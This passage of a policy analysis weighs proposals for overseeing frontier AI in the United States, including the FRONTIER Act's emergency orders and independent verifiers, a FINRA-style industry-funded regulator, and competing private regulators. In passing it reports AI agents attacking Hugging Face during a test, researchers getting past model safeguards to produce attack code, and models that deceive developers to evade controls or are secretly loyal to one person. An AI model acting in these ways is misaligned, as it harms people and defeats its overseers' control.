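| June 27 | Deadline for a written answer, if Anthropic had applied on June 13 to have the order lifted |
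| July 1 | Access to Fable 5 returned (the actual date) |
| July 12 | Deadline for the hearing decision, if Anthropic had asked on the first day |
| July 27 | Provisional order lapses |

Access returned after 19 days, so the 45-day and 90-day limits would have changed nothing. Review of a final order would not have helped either, because there would have been no final order. The hearing might have helped if Commerce had moved faster than the bill requires. The customer who sued in June would have been worse off under section 8, which bars anyone from challenging a provisional order except on constitutional grounds.

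The useful safeguards are the ones that apply on the first day. Commerce would have had to tell Anthropic what the danger was and what would end the order. With that information, the company's engineers could have started work on the new classifier on June 12, though the number of days saved is a guess. Congress would also have had the government's reasons by the Monday, and Commerce would have had to publish its reasons for lifting the order. The notice requirement might have added little, since officials could have argued that a 90-minute warning by telephone was enough.

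It is less clear that Commerce could have met the legal standard. Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable 5 to produce one working demonstration of an attack, which is far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A preliminary determination might have been enough for a provisional order, because the bill does not say how much evidence such a determination needs. At a hearing, Anthropic would have argued that other public models could produce the same demonstration. One part of the definition supports this argument, since help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available". But the definition excludes information people can already find only if they can find it somewhere "other than a foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model, so Commerce could have replied that a rival model's answers prove nothing. The same dispute would come up whenever several companies'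 models share an ability, and Congress could settle it with one sentence.

### Could an export order escape the exclusivity clause?

Section 8 would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law authorised such a restriction and expressly referred to section 8. A developer could ask the court in Washington to block an action that broke this rule. *Congress moves at tech pace* guesses that Congress is trying to take back some control from the executive.

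The clause as written probably would not cover the June letter. It covers an action only if officials took it "in whole or in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and officials could write a letter about foreign access without mentioning one. Anthropic would have had to prove that the stated grounds were not the real ones, and it had decent evidence. Officials acted within a day of hearing about a gap in the model's safeguards, and they lifted the controls after a new classifier closed the gap, even though this let foreigners use the model as freely as before.

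Even that might not have been enough, because the risk officials acted on must also have been catastrophic as the bill defines it. The clause would not have applied if Commerce had said it feared something smaller, such as a series of thefts costing $200 million. The government would then face strict procedures for the greatest dangers but could respond to smaller ones under export law, which has none of section 8's deadlines.

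Congress could close this gap by requiring any order that takes a released model away from users in the United States to go through section 8, whatever its legal grounds. This rule would have covered the June letter. But it would also force disputes over fraud or privacy into a procedure designed for catastrophes, so it would need exceptions, and officials would look for ways to use them.

Informal pressure is harder to limit by law. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 after a request from the White House. Section 8 makes an improper restriction "unenforceable", but a request like that was already unenforceable.

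### Who would run the system

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would do most of the routine work. This official would write the minimum standards for safety frameworks, license the IVOs and receive the incident reports. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary about an emergency order but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

The bill creates this office in one line of its definitions, which has the Secretary appoint the Under Secretary. As *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes, the president appoints every other Under Secretary of Commerce and the Senate confirms them. The post suggests this may be a quirk of naming, because the June draft gave similar duties to a CAISI director whom the Secretary would also have appointed. But that draft included $100 million a year and permission to pay technical experts above the usual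 government scale. The July bill has neither, and the fees it lets the office charge cover only the cost of registration. An official who depends on the Secretary for the job would find it hard to resist overreach, and the lack of money would leave the new office as short of expertise as CAISI.

The IVOs are supposed to supply much of that expertise. A very large developer chooses its own IVO from those the Under Secretary has licensed, and must give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, the IVO reports on whether the developer has done enough to make its models' expected benefits outweigh their catastrophic risks. The IVO sends the report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first. The developer has 14 days to describe its fixes, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether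 they are adequate. If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

An assessor that competes for clients has a reason to be lenient. The bill addresses this partly through licensing. The Under Secretary must find that an IVO is independent of the AI industry before licensing it, and must revoke the licence if models it verified prove inadequately safe, unless the IVO had flagged the problem and the developer ignored it. The bill leaves the detailed rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. Victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, so losing the licence is the main penalty for careless work.

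The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, would be one of two outside bodies overseeing this arrangement. It would report every year on how many IVOs exist, how independent they are of the industry and what threatens that independence. The GAO could not suspend a licence, but its first report would be due a year after enactment, probably before most IVOs had grown close to their clients.

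State attorneys general could sign up to receive incident reports and IVO assessments, and could sue developers for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. This is a check on capture, because a state could act when the federal government does nothing. But if the US Attorney General sues first, the states cannot sue over the same violations, and a later federal suit pauses a state case already under way. An administration friendly to the developer could file its own suit, settle it cheaply and probably end the state's case. The states would also have no part in enforcing or contesting emergency orders.

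In exchange, the July text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. This displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office lists the targets as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States would keep their powers over AI use, child protection and their own purchases.

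If the federal agency were captured, preemption would remove the regulators best placed to make up for it. Trahan has since changed course. On November 19 she published a new summary under which states could keep laws stricter than the federal rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the bill text by November 29.

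### Rival bills

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

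Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to both the Anthropic episode and the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but it may not fit either. The bill applies to incidents outside structured testing and to systems offered to other people, whereas the Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A covered system must also have earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, this requirement would exclude Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days when Commerce acted.

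The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is stricter about release. Before releasing models trained with more than 10^26 operations, developers would have to join an Energy Department testing programme and hand over whatever the department requested, including code and model weights, though they would not have to pass the tests.

| Bill | Who decides | On what finding | For how long | Who reviews | Status |
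|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | Commerce hearing, then one federal court | Introduced July 2026; Trahan has proposed a new preemption clause |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence | System can cause catastrophic harm | Sponsors' announcement gives no limit | Sponsors' announcement names nobody | House Homeland Security Committee |
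| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Secretary of Energy | None; developers must join the programme before release | Until the developer complies; programme ends after seven years unless renewed | No special procedure | Introduced September 2025; referred to Senate Commerce Committee |
| Great American AI Act draft | Nobody could stop a model; CAISI would license auditors | None | Limit on state laws lasts three years | No shutdown orders to review | Split into separate bills; some cleared the House Science Committee, none had reached the floor by mid-September |

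The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the four that sets detailed limits on an emergency power. The Energy bill would give officials more information before release, which might make emergencies rarer, but it does much less to restrain the department that holds the information.

### Objections from friends and critics

Some supporters think the FRONTIER Act would not let the government act early enough. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the IVO idea, wants officials to be able to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that developers would still decide for themselves whether a risky model's benefits justify releasing it (ARI, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*).

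An emergency order could take effect as quickly as the June letter did, but routine oversight would be slow to start. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the IVO rules, and the largest developers then have a year from the first licence to hire an IVO. The first compulsory assessment could easily come more than 18 months after the bill became law, though the July text would displace state laws at once.

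Carson also thinks the preemption clause is too broad, and fears that courts could apply it to laws protecting patients and consumers. The sponsors have answered this objection most fully. They narrowed the clause between June and July, which won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge, according to Lori Trahan's office, and Trahan's November summary goes further. Companies could object instead to the breadth of emergency orders. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs, so an order against one product could delay its successors.

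The threshold for coverage has the opposite fault. The Under Secretary may raise the figure of 10^26 operations but may not lower it, so some dangerous models will fall outside the law as training becomes more efficient. King, who otherwise supports the bill, wants the threshold to be adjustable in both directions. He also wants either high revenue or high spending to be enough to place a developer in the top tier, because a company that spends more than $10 billion before it sells anything would otherwise escape the IVO requirement.

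The lack of whistleblower protection is harder to defend, because the June draft included it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July text lets employees report incidents confidentially but gives them no new protection against being fired for it. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, mentions neither this omission nor the Under Secretary's dependence on the Secretary. Obernolte has a separate whistleblower bill, which went to a House committee in May 2025 and had not advanced by late November 2026.

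Protection matters more here because the Under Secretary would have no power to demand documents or summon witnesses in an investigation. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the office a reporting desk with no detectives. Outsiders, such as the tester who got attack code out of Corvus, would have little more success. The bill's reporting channel takes four kinds of incident: tampering with or theft of model weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. A bypass that has not yet hurt anyone is not obviously among them. Even if it were, the Under Secretary must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, and the agency could close the tester's file without explanation.

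Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the bill, conceded when it was introduced that it was "not perfect" but argued that Congress needed something that could pass. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that a month later he was seeking a September committee vote and new language on keeping models contained. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte told a September conference he hoped for a November hearing and that the package might be ready for a floor vote in December.

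Every bill that has not passed lapses when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and Lieu wants his passed before then. He is also drafting a bill on testing and audits that would leave stricter state laws in place. He joins the House Democratic leadership in January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports openings for bipartisan legislation but says its scope and timing are uncertain under divided government. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. To enact the exclusivity clause, Congress needs either the signature of the president whose powers the clause would limit or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

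## The case for an industry-funded body under a financial regulator

During the summer of 2026, several AI executives and at least one cabinet secretary took up the idea of a private body that would test frontier models and write rules for them. The AI industry would fund it, and a federal agency would supervise it. The template is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. The idea looked easier to get past the White House than a law limiting the president.

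### How FINRA works

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes and enforces an industry's rules under a government agency's supervision. It grew out of an association set up in 1939. Firms that sell securities to the public must join, pay its costs and obey its rules, which have the force of law. Its board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). A public governor must not have a material business relationship with a member firm, while an industry governor must have a current or recent one.

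The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, supervises FINRA. FINRA drafts rules and files them with the SEC, and they generally take effect only after the SEC approves them. The SEC can also rewrite or delete existing rules. In a disciplinary case, FINRA's staff bring the charges, a FINRA panel hears them, and a FINRA council hears the first appeal. Only then can the firm appeal to the SEC, and after that to a federal appeals court. In an AI version of this system, Halden would have to argue its case about Corvus twice within the private body before any government official heard it.

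### The two proposals

Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate, proposed an AI version in April 2026. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* suggested a "frontier AI regulatory organization" modeled partly on FINRA and the electric grid's reliability body. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his plan on July 14 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

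Hassabis wants a Standards Body with a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the funding, because the body would need leading engineers and a lot of compute. It would identify frontier models by their scores on a set of benchmarks, which it would update as the technology improved. This avoids relying on a fixed threshold, such as 10^26 operations, that becomes outdated. But nobody can run a benchmark on a model that does not exist yet, so the body would know less about training runs in progress.

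Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other high-risk areas, and would look for signs that an AI agent deceives people or gets around its safeguards. Once the testing method was shown to be "effective and robust", a model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the United States. Hassabis gives no date for this change and does not say who would decide that the method met that standard. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher quoted in *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), accepted the practical reasons for a voluntary start but wanted a precise timetable for ending the voluntary phase.

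The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger seemed to require one. Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, which is one reason Thomas thinks the full arrangement needs a statute.

Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg's Eastland and Cook reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it, and President Trump had not yet seen it. The plan was meant to satisfy Wall Street firms worried about AI-driven cyberattacks and AI companies frustrated by improvised orders. Only Hassabis's proposal includes the 30-day review, the list of risks and the voluntary start. It was still unclear what tests the regulator in Bessent's plan would run, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do.

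| | FINRA | Hassabis | Bessent plan, per Eastland and Cook | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Member firms | Mostly industry | Unclear | Companies that supply compute |
| Board | 12 public, 10 industry | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not reported | Independent majority of two or three |
| Supervisor | SEC | Federal government, agency not named | SEC | New agency in the Commerce Department |
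| Compulsory? | Yes | Not at first | Not reported | Yes, by statute |

### What the backers expect

The most concrete argument for an industry-funded body concerns pay. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. CAISSI's entire yearly allocation would pay for ten such engineers. A private body could match company salaries and borrow engineers from its members to keep its knowledge current.

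Insiders can also write rules faster than an agency that has to start by learning the subject. Hassabis suggests revising the tests every quarter at first. But the members would have little reason to keep writing rules, and Thomas expects that if left alone they would stop after one set that satisfied the statute. He would let the supervisor demand a rule by a deadline and write the rule itself if the body failed to respond adequately.

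Backers cite the June shutdown of Anthropic's models to argue for predictability: with known tests, a company could find out in advance what its model had to pass. Hassabis called the shutdown "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). But his proposal wouldn't stop the Commerce Department from sending another letter like the one in June, so a model could pass every test and still be shut down suddenly. For that predictability, companies would also need a limit on the government's other powers, such as the exclusivity clause in the FRONTIER Act.

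Thomas bases his argument about political distance on *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court case that lets a president dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. If no agency is protected from White House control, the best protection left may be a private board whose members can be removed only by the board itself. The leadership changes at CAISI in 2026 support his argument. Kahn reports that the administration replaced its first choice to lead the centre, Colin Burns, because Burns had once worked for Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months.

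The protection would be partial. In Thomas's design, the supervisor approves the body's rules and budget and can veto new directors, so a president who could not dismiss the board could still obstruct the body through the supervisor.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed Hassabis's idea, and David Sacks, who usually opposes anything like licensing, preferred it to direct federal regulation. Companies might welcome a competent regulator that ended the improvisation, but they would also welcome a lenient one, so their support is weak evidence of whether the body would be competent or lenient. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants something stricter. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he favors a government agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration that could block releases from its first day.

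### No decision since July

Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. On September 3, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) said the administration was reportedly still considering it. Later that month, Bessent told a House committee that the large labs must not have "regulatory capture", because it would stop innovation, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. He called for more open models instead. He seems to have meant that large companies could use regulation to hold back smaller ones, and a rulebook paid for and partly written by the largest developers would be an obvious way to do that.

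By early December the administration had not announced such a body. Under the White House accord, industry pays for oversight, as in the FINRA model, because each company hires its own auditor. But the accord's published milestones leave out the model's common rulebook, independent board and supervising agency. Bessent sits on the Super Intelligence Force, whose report in February could revive his plan.

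### When the examined pay the examiner

FINRA's record gives reasons for caution. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which studied the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". SLCG thought at least 13 firms deserved the label, but FINRA had given it to none. SLCG advises law firms that work on securities lawsuits, so its count may be too high, but FINRA's total of zero does not depend on SLCG's method. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) concludes from finance that self-regulation could be part of AI regulation but never all of it.

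Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy give the most detailed criticism of the FINRA model in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Vinh Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST. The paper calls the model a potentially reasonable answer to a real problem, then lists what its designers have left open. All three think the closest parallel to developers funding their own evaluators is the credit-rating business before 2008.

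A bank that bundled home loans into bonds chose a rating agency and paid for the rating. If one agency was strict, the bank could go to another. The agencies gave their top grade, triple-A, to tens of thousands of mortgage securities, and pension funds and other investors relied on those ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crash, found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that grade. The payment arrangement was only part of the problem, since the agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once.

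Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It created an office in the SEC to examine every registered rating agency each year, required the agencies to keep sales staff out of rating decisions, and told federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their own rules. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign agencies to certain bonds, so that issuers could no longer choose their own. The final law ordered a study first, and the SEC never set up the board. Issuers still generally choose the agency and pay it, although researchers have tested assigned auditors in other industries with some success.

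The parallel is imperfect, because a brokerage cannot leave FINRA for a more lenient competitor. Once membership was compulsory, an AI developer would have no alternative to the Standards Body either. The danger is greater during the voluntary phase, when a company that dislikes the tests can stop submitting models and stop paying. It is also greater where developers pick their own assessor, as they would under the White House accord or when choosing among the FRONTIER Act's IVOs.

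A majority of public governors does not fully solve the problem. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts of interest over time and the board's priorities shift with them. A test applied only at appointment would miss a professor who might join with no ties to the industry and three years later run a laboratory that depends on free computing time from a developer.

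### Dividing the money and securing access

Their main remedy is to split the work into three parts and fund each separately.

- Safety specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean. No money from an AI company would go into this work.
- Infrastructure means the shared software and equipment for running tests. Companies would pay for it through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, so that results from different evaluators were comparable.
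- Evaluation means testing the models. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would do it, for example the research organisation RAND for national security together with the Center for Democracy & Technology for civil rights.

A developer that wanted an easier standard would then have no budget to threaten, because its money would pay only for equipment that every evaluator uses. The weak point is that money for the specifications would have to come from foundations or from Congress, which has given CAISSI little funding. Nguyen and colleagues also do not say exactly who would pay the evaluators.

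Thomas instead proposes a levy on the companies that supply compute, with a minimum and a maximum set by statute. The companies would pass the cost on to their customers, so no single developer would pay enough to have much influence. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell much of this compute and also build models, so they would not be neutral. But none of them could cut its payment after a bad test result, which removes the threat that made the rating agencies accommodating.

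Funding is of little use to an evaluator without access to the model. Companies now grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements, and can give less next time if they dislike a finding. Nguyen and colleagues want each developer to sign a single agreement to provide funding and access for several years, so that it cannot quietly withdraw either. The agreement would also cover models the developer uses only internally. Hassabis's 30-day review happens just before release, so it would have come too late for the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the July attack on Hugging Face.

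Some findings would also be dangerous to share. A test of a model's hacking ability might produce a national security secret, which a FINRA examination of a brokerage does not. Early access to every leading model would also attract spies. The body would lose its independence if intelligence agencies took over the work in response, but if it avoided secret matters altogether, nobody would examine the worst dangers. Nguyen and colleagues would have a small group of intelligence staff advise on threats without writing the tests. The public would see unclassified ratings, the developer would get confidential findings, and the details of dangerous abilities would stay classified.

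Even well-funded evaluators would have to use immature methods. Models learn to score near the maximum on benchmarks, results often come without a stated margin of error, and a certificate may describe a model that its developer has since changed. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want the body to certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring, and to call its early findings provisional. This is honest, but it makes Hassabis's second phase harder to justify, because a government that bars a model from the market needs a test it can defend.

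### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give government power to a private body unless a government agency supervises it closely. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* explains that FINRA's opponents use this doctrine to argue that FINRA, if it is private, has too much power and too little oversight. They also argue that if FINRA is part of the government, its hearing officers hold their posts unlawfully because they were not appointed as the Constitution requires.

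Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, has made both arguments. In March 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money, ordered it to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution and expelled it. Alpine appealed within FINRA and also sued. In April 2023, with the appeal pending, FINRA began a fast-track expulsion, saying that Alpine had violated its order more than 35,000 times.

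The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in November 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a firm this way before the SEC reviewed the decision. FINRA then changed its rules to require that review. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's case in June 2025, and the remaining questions went back to a trial judge, Beryl Howell. On April 23, 2026, Howell ruled for FINRA on seven of eight claims and found that her court lacked jurisdiction over the last, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. She held that FINRA is a private body and that the SEC supervises it closely enough. Alpine's lawyer announced an appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

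Howell's decision is encouraging for an AI version of FINRA, but other challenges continue and other judges may disagree. Two brokerages sued FINRA in Delaware in April, according to InvestmentNews' *Broker-dealers sue FINRA, claim enforcement powers violate the Constitution* (2026), and another case is before the Washington appeals court.

The doctrine would matter little while Hassabis's scheme was voluntary, but it would apply once a developer needed the body's approval to sell a model. The supervisor would then have to approve the body's rules, and Thomas thinks it should also be able to enforce them itself. If courts treated the withdrawal of a model like the expulsion of a brokerage, the body could confirm the Corvus flaw within hours but could not order Halden to act until a government official had reviewed the decision. The supervisor would need its own experts to make that review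 fast and meaningful. The SEC has more experience of supervising such bodies than any other agency, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical knowledge and security clearances to judge cyber or biological threats. He would build the supervisor from the part of CAISSI that tests models.

Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents brokers in other suits against FINRA, similarly complains that SEC review is "symbolic at best" because the SEC relies on a record that FINRA compiled. Kennedy has an interest in making this argument, but it would be stronger for AI, where a supervisor without its own testers would have to rely on the private body's account of its tests.

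Closer supervision would make the body easier to defend in court but also more exposed to politics. For example, SEC commissioners appoint the members of the board that oversees company auditors, and *The Dynamics of Self Regulatory Adjudication* (Washington, 2025) recounts how the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, recently dismissed that board's chair, Erica Williams. Thomas would restrict the AI supervisor's edits to listed subjects, require it to explain them and let judges settle disputes. Each restriction would help protect the AI body from a president, but would also help a future challenger like Alpine argue that the government's supervision was too weak.

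## The case for dividing the power among several bodies

Some writers argue that no single person or body should hold all the powers over frontier AI, because companies will eventually capture any sole holder or politicians will abuse its powers. They therefore think it is a mistake to look for the right holder. Their objection applies to a president, a Secretary of Commerce or a FINRA-style board, since each would hold most of the power alone.

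How a law divides the power affects which danger it reduces. Suppose three bodies oversee a model. Each has an independent 10 percent chance of ignoring a real danger because companies have captured it, and a 10 percent chance of ordering a shutdown for an improper reason. If any one of them can order a shutdown, a dangerous model stays on sale only when companies have captured all three, a one-in-a-thousand chance, but the chance of an improper shutdown rises to 27 percent. If all three must agree, the two figures swap. If two of the three must agree, both fall to just under 3 percent.

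The 10 percent figure is invented, and the calculation holds only if the bodies fail independently. If one president appoints all three, or the same companies pay all three, they will tend to fail together, and dividing the power achieves little.

### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) applies this thinking to the developers. It compares having a single project with having several competing projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can.

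Forethought expects that merging Western projects into one would reduce racing less than it might seem. Teams inside the single project could still compete, and regulation could slow down several separate projects. Competition also has safety benefits, because rivals have a reason to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Something like this happened in June 2026, when researchers at Amazon, which builds its own models, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

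The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western compute might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time for safety work, but China might respond by pooling its own compute, perhaps faster. A central project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several companies. China might also try to slow it down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A government that set up the project to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause the project.

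A single project would be easier to guard, but it would also be a more valuable target, so attackers might strike earlier and with more resources. Forethought thinks centralising would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and would have a stronger motive. The government could also protect several projects, or require them to protect themselves.

The deciding reason to divide power among several projects is that a single project would concentrate it. Without competitors, fewer people would have both the skill and the motive to expose misconduct, such as training a model to be secretly loyal to one person. A single project would have no commercial need to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, because a president can give one project more attention than each of several.

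A company with competitors has to sell good products to survive, but a single project would do so only if its rules required it. Forethought has seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own rules, so it leans against centralising. However, it calls the question very unclear and thinks that whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters more than which one is chosen.

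This conclusion depends on which danger a person fears most. Forethought puts the chance of disaster from misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend) at under 10 percent, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who puts the chance at 50 percent, and thinks only a single project could pause in time, might reasonably accept the concentration of power.

### Would a training-only project stay limited?

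Forethought also suggests a compromise in which a central project would only train models and test their safety. It would have to share access to models close to its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them to the public. There would then be no race within the West to train the largest model, and the project could not use its lead to dominate the markets for AI products.

A ban on selling products does not cover the project's internal use of its models. A newly trained model usually needs further training before anyone can tell what it can do, so the project would have to build the capable version to test it. Its staff would have that version first and would want to use it to speed up their own research.

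Somebody would also have to decide which companies get access, and how far their models may lag behind the best one. The White House's choice of trusted partners under unpublished criteria shows how easily such decisions can become favours. Congress could require equal terms for every company that meets published conditions, and could set the permitted lag. Forethought proposes making a private developer with a large lead sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Outsiders could check a figure like that, though each sale would give thieves another place to steal the weights from.

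The companies would have a commercial reason to complain if the project withheld its best work, but some might stay quiet because they would depend on the project for the product they sell. The limit would probably work fairly well against a project that wanted to make money, but much less well against a president who wanted to use the models for surveillance, which requires no sales.

### Private regulators that compete

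The regulator can be divided as well as the developer. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed that governments license private organisations to regulate AI developers in competition with one another. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and is a co-founder of Anthropic, so the idea comes partly from the industry it would regulate. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, explain how it could reduce the risk that people use frontier models to make biological weapons:

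1. The government sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed private regulator.
2. A government expert group sets the outcome. A regulator's tests must give "high confidence" that a model does not help non-state groups make certain listed toxins.
3. Private regulators apply for licences, each with its own testing methods, and the group licenses several.
4. Each developer chooses a regulator, pays it and follows its requirements. It may switch to another later.
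5. The expert group keeps checking the regulators' results, and can suspend or revoke a licence.

The regulators compete on price and efficiency but not on strictness, because all of them must reach the same outcome. The scheme is meant to solve two problems. Governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and when they leave the details to companies or industry standards bodies, unelected people make political choices about acceptable risk. Under the scheme, officials make those choices, and investors have a reason to pay for better testing tools.

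Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, contrasts a system of several private regulators with FINRA, which has no competitor. The SEC could hardly close FINRA, since no other body could take over its work the next day. With several private regulators, the government can close one, and that regulator's clients can move to another.

The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator, as banks could take their bonds to another rating agency before 2008. Hadfield accepts that private regulators will want to please their clients, but points out that a regulator loses all its clients if the government revokes its licence. Rival regulators also have a reason to report one that cheats, and there would be far fewer regulators than developers for officials to watch. Hadfield and Clark attribute the rating agencies' failure partly to a lack of formal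 government oversight, and draw the same lesson from the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Before the crashes, government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight was inadequate.

This defence suits a large market with frequent, visible accidents. If the clients of one self-driving car regulator have too many crashes, officials can see it in the figures. But officials cannot wait for several biological attacks before judging a regulator, so they would have to judge it with their own tests, using the same immature methods as everybody else.

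The frontier market is also very small. Hadfield and Clark concede that competition among regulators is hard to sustain when only two or three companies build a type of AI. The FRONTIER Act's top tier would contain about five companies. If four regulators shared five clients, most would have only one and could not afford to lose it, so regulators would be under the most pressure to be lenient with the most dangerous models. Hadfield also says the scheme's integrity depends "entirely" on the government's ability to regulate the regulators. If companies captured the licensing agency, every private regulator could become lenient at once.

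### Ball's voluntary version

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) builds on this idea but makes it voluntary. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which developed the IVO idea. He expects other groups besides AI companies to try to influence a central regulator. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies stand to lose from AI, and a single agency would give them one place to lobby for rules that slow it down.

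A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers every year. Some commissioners would serve because they run relevant agencies, and Congress and the president would appoint the rest. A developer that joined and passed its audit would be protected from tort liability (lawsuits over harm) when a customer misused its model. It would lose that protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

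To discourage leniency, Ball would let the commission revoke the licence of a private body that ignores a client's failures. Every developer that body had certified would then lose protection from lawsuits, so a careful company would have a reason to avoid a body with low standards.

The commission's threat to close a body gets weaker as the body gets bigger. If three of the five leading developers used the same body, closing it would expose all three to lawsuits, so the commission might well decide not to. A company could then feel safest with the most popular body, whatever its standards.

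Neither the commission nor the private bodies could stop a release. Such a system would be hard for a president to abuse, but also of little use in an emergency. People hurt by a customer's misuse of a certified model usually could not sue its developer.

States have begun to try milder forms of the idea. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a Connecticut pilot with up to five verifiers and a California law under which the state will designate verifiers. According to Fathom, a company that passes in Connecticut gets a seal of approval and evidence to support it in court, which is much less protection than immunity. Neither law requires developers to hire a verifier, so these programs may show whether companies want verification, but not how verifiers behave when every developer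 has to choose one.

### Existing regulators and the states

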